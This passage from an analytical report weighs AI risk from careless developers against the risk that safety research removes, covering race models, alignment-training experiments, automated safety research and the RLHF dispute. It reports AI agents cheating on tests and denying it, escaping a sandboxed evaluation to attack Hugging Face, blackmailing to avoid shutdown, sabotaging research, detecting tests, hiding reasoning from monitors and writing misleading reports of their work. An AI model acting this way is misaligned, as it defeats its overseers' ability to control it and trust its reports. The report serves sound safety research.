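The table doesn't rank how seriously companies take safety. One of Google's models cheated almost eight times as often as another, and the company's attitude to catastrophe can hardly have changed that much from one model to the next. Differences in training, and in how much effort went into this particular problem, are more likely explanations. Performance also varies between kinds of safety. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in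 the material an agent reads. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, which is worse than the leaders, but the two worst models in the table are both closed, so an assessor who used openness to identify careless developers would miss their developers.

These rates also cannot be used as values for r and f. Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but that does not mean xAI is 60 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Loss of control requires ability and access as well as a tendency to misbehave, and a cheating rate is mainly evidence of the tendency. A weak agent that cheats constantly could be less dangerous than a very capable one that cheats once in a thousand runs and chooses when. The weak agent's developer will also notice the problem more easily. Cheating is still relevant, though, and Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August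 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Other tests suggest that f is well above zero. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses an automated monitor to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. These results are compatible with Gray Swan's low figures, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs will almost certainly cheat at some point if it gets enough tasks.

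### Incidents at a company with safety staff

One of the most serious AI incidents so far came from OpenAI, which employs safety researchers and made the model with the lowest score in Gray Swan's table. This suggests that carelessness may not be the main source of danger, since if it were, the worst incidents should come from companies that do little about safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that should have kept them offline, and their attempt to cheat on the test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that marked the test.

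Like OpenAI, Anthropic seems careful but has this problem. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

One response is that OpenAI is less careful than it looks. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company disbanded its "Superalignment" team in 2024 and that, according to press reports, it broke a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the team's problem. Employing safety researchers does not make a company careful if it does not give them what they need. But if we called a developer careless whenever something went wrong, carelessness would explain every incident by definition, and we could not use r − f to judge whether precautions work.

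The other possibility is that even real precautions fail fairly often with systems this capable. Then f is high and C is smaller than it looked. In the example at the start of this section, raising f from 0.3 to 0.45 cuts the first part of C from 4 points to 1. An incident at a careful company is therefore evidence that the baseline risk is higher and that less of the total risk is due to developers who ignore safety.

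Published incidents are an unreliable way to compare companies, though, because a company has to notice an incident and then decide to reveal it. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, notices 16 and publishes them all. Another has 60, notices 12 and publishes 3. The second has three times as many incidents, but looks more than five times as safe in the public record. Developers who watch their agents closely and publish what they find tend to look worse than those who don't.

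Disclosure by the careful companies is incomplete too. Hugging Face revealed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later found traces of agents, some of which they link to OpenAI, from at least two months before the incidents already reported (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). Tests that an outsider runs on every company's models, as Gray Swan does, avoid this bias. But they cover released models, and the July incident happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

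### How careless developers change what others do

The term d covers the harm that careless developers do without building anything dangerous themselves. One way to think about it is the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety is the chance that it avoids disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. A team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1, and as good as its own success when e = 0.

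Extra safety makes a victory more valuable but less likely, so each team has to balance the two, given what it expects the others to do. The answer depends on what the teams know. Working out the model with e = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
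| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

The risk is much lower when µ is 4, because differences in capability then matter more and cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. More teams mean a higher risk in every row of the table. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, but only at a larger µ. At µ = 10, going from two such teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Reducing the hostility between teams, e, also lowers the risk. With two teams that know everything and µ = 1, halving e cuts the risk from 67% to 42%.

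Risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because they then have no special reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak can win only by giving up safety. AI developers today are probably somewhere between the last two rows, since they can learn a lot from public benchmarks about their rivals' released models but little about what those rivals have in private.

If the teams have complete information, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose and still win. Suppose the leader is ahead by L and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − L, and winning that way is worth about s − L to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s − L is at most (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to L/e.

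In this model, competition alone can make teams careless, even though they all understand the danger. A rival that dismisses the danger raises the risk further. Suppose the runner-up thinks the danger is negligible and spends nothing on safety. To stay ahead, the leader must now keep its own safety below L. If L is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader could have kept its safety at 0.6 against an ordinary rival, for a 40% risk of disaster. Against the dismissive rival, it must keep its safety just under 0.3, for a risk of about 70%. The dismissive team therefore adds about 30 percentage points of risk even though it loses the race.

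The effect disappears if e is 1, because an ordinary rival would then press the leader just as hard. It also disappears if the lead is greater than 1, since the leader can then be completely safe and still stay ahead. The lag therefore matters here too, because a careless developer far behind puts little pressure on the leaders, while one close behind may do most of its harm through that pressure. The model leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that safety always slows a developer down, though a company may find that a reliable agent sells better, and it doesn't allow any team to stop.

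Racing can also make AI less safe even when no developer deliberately cuts precautions. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which AI stays safe as long as its capability does not exceed the level that safety methods can handle. Suppose those methods can handle level 10 and improve by one level a year, while capability stands at 8 and rises by two levels a year. Capability catches up after two years, at level 12. If a race doubles capability growth to four levels a year, capability reaches level 12 after one year, when safety methods can handle only level 11.

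A race that doubles the speed of AI progress halves the time safety researchers have with each generation of AI assistants. This weakens the objection that safety research also speeds up as AI improves, because researchers have better systems to study and to use as assistants. The objection holds only if the race also brings in enough money and computing power to make safety research twice as fast at each level of AI capability. The paper predicts that competition will instead pull resources away from safety. It adds that some precautions, such as legislation, take time however good the AI is. Racing also makes testing for danger less useful, since a test helps only if the developer can stop when the result is bad.

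How much pressure a dismissive developer puts on others depends on what those others want. One payoff table in *Against racing to AGI*, based on many of the assumptions that advocates of racing make, gives a country 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments that understood superintelligence would rank the outcomes differently. Because a race could bring war or loss of control, they would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if they expected others to. An agreement could then hold if each side could check that the other was complying.

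This ranking depends on the competitors believing in the danger. A government or company that thinks the risk is negligible would still prefer to race alone, and others who can see this have reason to race as well. A single dismissive competitor might therefore start a race that nobody else wanted, if it were capable enough for the others to fear.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that such pressure can be resisted. People often hold back from valuable technologies out of caution. Almost nobody pursues human cloning, although countries have made no explicit agreement about it, and American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. These cases show that economic incentives do not always prevail. But in many of them, law or stigma also restrained the people who would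 have gone ahead, and a careful AI company cannot restrain a careless one by itself. Voluntary caution may even help careless companies get ahead, though that is a drawback of safety measures and so belongs in B.

Grace's point also affects how much of the pressure to count in C. If a company cuts testing from three months to one because a careless rival is close behind, it adds risk, and the rival is partly responsible. That risk belongs in d only if the company would otherwise have tested for the full three months. A company that would have found another reason to release early is itself a careless developer.

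## Estimating the risk that safety research removes

A piece of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only if several things all happen. It has to find something true that nobody else would have found in time. The developer that matters, which in the simplest race model is the one that first builds dangerous AI, has to adopt the result. The method then has to work on systems much stronger than those the researchers had. Multiplying these chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed, gives the chance that the project makes a difference. Here is an example with invented values:

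| What has to happen | Chance | Product if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The work finds something true | 0.3 | 10% |
| Nobody else would have found it in time | 0.5 | 6% |
| The developer that matters adopts it | 0.4 | 7.5% |
| It still works on much stronger systems | 0.5 | 6% |
| All four | 0.03 | |

The expected reduction in risk is 3% of the risk from the problem that the method solves. If that problem accounts for 10 percentage points of the chance of catastrophe, the expected reduction is 0.3 points. In the earlier formula q × g, q is adoption and g combines everything else.

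The chance of a true finding is the lowest here, so it has the most room for improvement, and making it certain would more than triple the product. But the accuracy of the estimate depends more on how uncertain each chance is. Suppose a team's record puts its chance of a true finding between 0.2 and 0.4, while the chance that its method works on much stronger systems could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8. Varying the first chance across its range gives a product between 2% and 4%, while varying the second gives one between 0.3% and 4.8%. The second chance will usually add the most uncertainty, because nobody can test a method on systems that do not exist yet.

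The field's chance of success is lower than the separate chances of its projects suggest, because many projects can fail for the same reason. If 100 projects worked on the same problem and each had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 95%. But all 100 fail together if the leading developer ignores safety research, or if current methods all fail on stronger systems for the same reason. Even if some project were certain to find something new and true, the chance of avoiding both failures would be only 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A project that would work for a different reason from the others, or that makes adoption more likely, may therefore be worth more than another project of the usual kind.

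### How many people do safety research

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical safety research and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

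The total is probably too low. It includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and readers found some of these numbers surprisingly small. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full time, which leaves out people who spend only part of their time on it. One reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. Growth since 2022 is also uncertain because the new list includes organisations that the old one missed.

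One branch of the field allows a rough check of McAleese's staff estimate. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff are trying to work out how AI models function internally. The organisations that McAleese lists under interpretability, the wider subject that includes this work, have about 120 staff in total. Some interpretability researchers work at organisations he lists under other subjects, so the two estimates are compatible, but his may be moderately too low.

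Safety staff are a small minority inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and describes spending on safety roles as negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems. The imbalance may be increasing, since a commenter on McAleese's post thinks the capabilities field is growing by 30% to 40% a year, while McAleese's model has technical safety staff growing by 21%.

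Headcount does not measure how much risk anyone removes. McAleese points out that the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, while one person discovered the law of gravitation. Extra staff mainly raise the chance of finding something true, with diminishing returns. Two independent teams that each have a 0.3 chance of solving a problem have a 0.51 chance between them, which would raise the 3% in the example to 5.1% at best. If the developer that matters would not use the solution, the second team removes no further risk. Counting staff also gives the same weight to someone who stops a chatbot from being rude and someone who studies whether it could deceive its developers. A company with 50 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher is therefore not necessarily adding 50 times as much risk as it removes.

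### Whether alignment training carries over

Better evidence comes from experiments on alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developer wants. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this failure. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

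The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the tests. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team then tried conversations in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. These were much less like the tests, but they reduced misbehaviour to about 1% and needed a twenty-eighth as much training data as close imitations of the tests that did equally well. They also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, which training on close imitations had not done.

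A separate experiment trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results make it more likely that alignment research can find something true, and show that it can carry over from models giving advice to models acting as agents. They are much weaker evidence about stronger systems. The team worked mainly on small and medium-sized models and has no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. The team also doesn't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

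Other experiments suggest that success depends heavily on the details. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and gave the third neither kind. It then trained all three in reasoning, without any safety training.

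On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the first two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the copies did not differ significantly on average. The documents about bad behaviour even led to the better score on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that exposure to any text about alignment may have mattered more than how the AI in the documents behaved.

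This does not refute the Anthropic result, because the documents differed and the Anthropic team did not rely on fictional scenarios alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) may explain some of the difference. It reports that documents about how a model should behave can change what the model learns from later alignment training, so two models given the same later training can end up with different values. If the documents work partly in this way, an experiment without later safety training would miss much of their benefit.

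OpenAI has also had more encouraging results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computing power on 44 of 53 independent tests, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, and did significantly worse on 3. In a stricter experiment, all the new conversations were about health, yet the model also became less likely to deceive people or cheat at programming.

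People who do this work are generally more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, concludes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious approach generalised poorly and the team had to try many datasets to find a better one. A successful published method shows what is possible, but the estimate needs the chance that a typical project succeeds, counting those whose results nobody found worth publishing.

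Even a perfect score on a misalignment test can mislead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's research at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment and had realised it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained the model on imitations of its blackmail tests, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their own experiments, because the models they used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. A model could still recognise that a scenario is artificial without having read about it.

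There is already some evidence that safety methods weaken as models improve. One common method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding by looking for ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Reading a model's written reasoning still works, but anyone who assumed it would work equally well on every later model would have overestimated its value.

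In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. An assessor can hold both views by giving a method a high chance of working on current models and a low chance of working on much stronger ones. The experiments described here justify raising the first estimate a good deal, but they hardly reduce the uncertainty in the second.

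The chance that a safety method is adopted depends on which developer is the first to build dangerous AI. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on all its main models since Claude Opus 4.5, so if Anthropic is first, the chance is close to 1. Other companies can read the paper, but the team warns that different base models may respond differently and that undocumented details may affect the results. A company that has to repeat months of experiments to get the benefit may not adopt the methods.

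### Who would have done the work anyway

A researcher's counterfactual credit is the share of a discovery's risk reduction that would not have happened without them. If someone else would have made the discovery two years later, the researcher's work lowers risk only if the developer needs it within those two years. A 20% chance of that gives a credit of 0.2.

Commercially useful safety work should probably get little of this credit, since companies would pay for reliable agents anyway. Training models with human feedback, for example, made chatbots much more useful. Theoretical work on systems that do not exist yet has no customers, so it may well not get done if the people who care about it stop.

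However, commercial usefulness makes safety research more likely to happen anyway, and also makes developers more likely to adopt it. A commercially useful project might have a 0.6 chance of finding something true, a 0.1 chance that nobody else would have found it in time, a 0.9 chance of adoption and a 0.4 chance of working on much stronger systems. Multiplying these gives 2.2%. A theoretical project with chances of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, in the same order, gets 1.4%. These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them would reverse the ranking, so neither kind of work is better in general. MIRI's early theory, for example, was unlikely to have been developed by others, but it turned out to be of little use to developers.

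Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards work with more immediate uses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has given up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models, and now tries to solve problems directly and measures progress by experiment. The Anthropic team now gives more weight to research that could help within 18 months. These changes should make the research more likely to produce true findings and to be adopted, but other people at a company are also most likely to work on urgent problems. The Google DeepMind team tries to choose problems where it has a comparative advantage, meaning that its skills help more there than they would elsewhere. That should preserve some counterfactual credit, provided other teams really are worse placed to solve those problems.

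Defenders of early research reply that part of its value is in training people. Someone who spent 2018 on a theory that nobody used may be running a useful team by 2026, and if researchers wait until a problem is commercially important, nobody experienced will be available to work on it. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* give this some support. The paper's blackmail test came from earlier safety research, and its technique of training on artificial documents resembles one that Anthropic had used to build models for practising safety audits.

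The chain for a single discovery leaves these benefits out, so an assessor should add them separately. They also need a baseline, because some of the same people would have learned to run large experiments in ordinary machine-learning jobs and could have moved into safety later. Safety research should get extra credit only for the people who would not otherwise have moved into safety, and for whatever the others learned that ordinary jobs do not teach.

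### Whether AI can do the work

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could raise the output of both safety and capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. An AI working to make another model faster or better at mathematics can check its progress after every experiment. Progress on honesty is harder to check, because a model that has only learned to hide its misbehaviour may get the same score as an honest one.

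AI could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research if less of safety work is measurable. Suppose AI does measurable work ten times as fast as people and gives no help with the rest, and a project needs both. If 90% of capabilities work is measurable, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 5.3. If only half of safety work is measurable, safety research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even much faster AI could not raise that factor above 2, because the unmeasurable half would still take as long as before.

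Where good measurements exist, AI already does safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures, including deception and flattery, to correct in other models. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, looked at the results and tried again. A monitoring agent checked its proposals, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

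Depending on the failure, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. On deception it closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers. Claude had an advantage because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. But the best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

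Anthropic then tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% that the released model achieved. This gives some reason to hope that alignment research can keep up with stronger models, though nobody has checked whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

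Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could measure success. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, where flawed human judgment could miss an AI's errors. On flattery, 98% of Claude's proposals used a single published technique, so much of its success came from refining an existing human idea. The experiment therefore shows that AI can speed up the measurable part of safety research, but not how large that part is.

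When work is harder to measure, the AI's own account of its results can mislead reviewers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers that they had accomplished something they had not. In some cases, the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Even on tasks with clear benchmarks, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). It thinks its monitor caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but this evidence may be disappearing from newer models.

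Chan and colleagues note that shortages of computing power could also hold back capabilities research. The training runs in Chen's experiment took about 30 minutes each on a single chip. If safety experiments often need this little computing power, shortages might slow safety research less than capabilities research. There is little direct evidence either way, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare AI's progress on safety and capabilities research tasks, and ask staff on safety and other teams how much AI speeds up their work.

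Automation also changes how much credit a human researcher should expect. When Chen and colleagues started Claude with ideas from experienced researchers, its results did not improve. If AI will soon do most of the work on measurable failures, a person who works on them now mainly makes the results arrive a year or two sooner. That person may earn more credit by working out how to measure the failures that no benchmark covers, which would also give the AI more problems it can solve.

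## Subtracting the speed-up that safety work gives to AI progress

Safety research can make dangerous AI arrive sooner, which leaves people less time to prepare. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". This report calls them speed-up and counts them as part of B, the risk that safety research adds by backfiring.

Safety work can speed up AI progress in several ways. A technique meant for safety may also improve products. For example, some safety researchers try to model what people want, which also helps recommendation, advertising, search and translation systems. A safety team's finding may show competitors what is possible, such as that a model can do a month's programming unaided. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may attract money and talented people to building it. People who worry about AI may also start their own AI companies.

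Subtracting the speed-up from the benefits of safety research requires converting time into risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year before dangerous AI arrives would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Making dangerous AI arrive a week earlier would then raise that chance by about 0.02 points. Losing some weeks would add more risk than losing others. If a discovery makes chatbots arrive a week early and later systems follow at their usual intervals, the lost week comes from a time when safety researchers had little to study. If the discovery also attracts investment that makes AI improve faster from then on, some of the lost time comes from just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers would have had the most realistic systems to study.

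### The dispute over human feedback

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, train a separate "reward model" to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted ratings.

Paul Christiano began working on RLHF full time at OpenAI in 2017. He saw it as a simple version of the most plausible alignment strategy, in which people judge an AI's actions by their likely consequences and train it to do what they would approve of. His colleagues later applied it to language models and then to products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022, and some people in AI safety argued that the work on RLHF had done more harm than good.

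In 2023 Christiano explained why he still thought RLHF research had done good. He argued that researchers can't easily work on the harder alignment problems until somebody has put the basic solutions into practice, and that warnings about the limits of RLHF would persuade few people if nobody had built it. He added that more ambitious proposals, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgments, and that the work taught safety researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

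He thought the speed-up was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small too. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also expected part of any delay to be made up later, because people who underestimate AI for longer will invest more suddenly when they notice.

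A critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, effects the critic thought were worth roughly $10 billion of added investment in capabilities. The critic also doubted that others had been about to do the same, since the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Some defenders of RLHF had also said earlier that it probably wouldn't happen without them. They could hardly take credit for the safety benefits on those grounds and then deny responsibility for the speed-up because someone else would have done the work.

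Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF, and that the point of doing it early was to get started on the next problem. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its free and simple chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, perhaps when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, and GPT-3, better chips and Google's decisions all get credit on the same scale, the effects add up to far more than the variation in AI investment they are supposed to explain.

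Christiano and the critic disagreed less than the $10 billion figure suggested. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and estimated eight to sixteen weeks. If bringing AGI forward by a year adds 1 point of risk, Christiano's estimate implies 0.02 to 0.08 points of added risk, and the critic's implies 0.15 to 0.3. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less.

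Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically and abusively after its release in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded from this that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Neither side could settle the point because neither knew how Microsoft had trained it.

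RLHF is now a routine part of training chatbots. This supports Christiano's view that companies would have adopted it eventually, but it doesn't show how much later. Developers have since added ratings by other AI systems and, in mathematics and programming, rewards based on automatic checks of the answers. Much of the later progress in reasoning came from the rewards based on automatic checks, which need no human ratings, so RLHF probably accounts for a smaller share of what AI can do today than in 2022.

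RLHF's safety benefits are harder to trace. It gave researchers real failures to study, such as models that become better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. But Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need. He also thought RLHF was a weaker argument against his side than the fact that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all.

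### Whether speed-up matters if failure is the default

In 2015 Wei Dai asked Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, how he could tell whether MIRI's research was doing good, given that it might help others build unsafe AI. Soares answered that the default path led almost entirely to failure, so research that helped others build unsafe AI would rarely turn a success into a failure. It would mostly hasten failures that were coming anyway. It would also create some successes, and he thought that was a fair trade-off.

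His example was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things one could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of pi. A good theory of how to reason about it would probably bring AGI closer. But Soares would rather have AGI in ten years, built on a solid theory, than in twenty years, built from 19 years of hacks and one year of patches.

The argument depends heavily on the baseline risk. Suppose that the work adds 2 percentage points of success but turns a tenth of the successes that would have happened anyway into failures:

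| Baseline risk | Successes without the work | Successes lost to speed-up | Net change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.5 points | +1.5 points |
| 80% | 20% | 2 points | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 points | −3 points |
| 20% | 80% | 8 points | −6 points |

Soares's reasoning works for someone who puts the risk at 95%, but few experts put it that high. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a somewhat different disaster a 10% chance, even if AI progress is rapid.

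However, an optimist might not accept that the speed-up spoils one-tenth of successes. Someone who puts the risk at 20% because they think alignment is easy would expect a few months' less preparation to spoil very few. With an 80% chance of success, safety work reduces risk overall as long as the speed-up spoils fewer than one in 40 successes. Someone else may put the risk at 20% because they expect governments and companies to test patiently and hold systems back. Those successes depend on having time, so the speed-up might spoil more than a tenth of them.

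The 2-point figure is also doubtful for an optimist. If the baseline chance of failure is 95%, a 2-point reduction means that the work prevents about one failure in 48. If it prevents the same share of failures when the baseline is 20%, it lowers the chance of failure by only 0.4 points, and it does net good only if it turns fewer than one in 190 successes into failures.

Pessimists also have some reason to question the one-tenth. If success has only a 5% chance, it may well depend on something slow, like an international agreement. Soares saw large-scale global coordination as the other path to success and strongly supported attempts to widen it. Anything that brings AGI closer leaves less time to negotiate. Still, the speed-up would have to turn 40% of those successes into failures to cancel the gain of 2 points.

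The calculation also treats an early catastrophe as no worse than a late one. If extinction comes in ten years instead of twenty, everyone alive loses ten years of life, which most people would count as a serious harm even if the chance of extinction were the same.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report how their work affects capabilities as well as safety, so that readers can see whether total risk falls. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making AI more transparent, includes an early attempt. In a list of questions and answers about side effects, it says the work might hasten dangerous AI because people may worry less about AIs deceiving them, and developers and countries may then race harder. This worry is sensible, but the paper doesn't estimate how large the effect would be, and researchers have an obvious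 interest in judging their own work favorably.

Others have looked for something they can measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge. From these they extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. These are some of the results:

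| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
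| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could train a bigger model, score higher on those benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

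Sometimes the problem is how a score is calculated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, and another is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, both are perfectly calibrated. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.09. The second does better because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1%.

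None of these correlations measures speed-up. A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a safety benchmark, which doesn't imply that research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable. It does suggest that the problem would shrink anyway as models improve, which lowers the estimate of S, the risk that safety research removes, but provides little evidence about B. A low correlation doesn't rule out speed-up either. For example, resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve with capability, but it may still bring in revenue that pays for training the next model. The study also leaves out transparency and other areas that had no established benchmarks.

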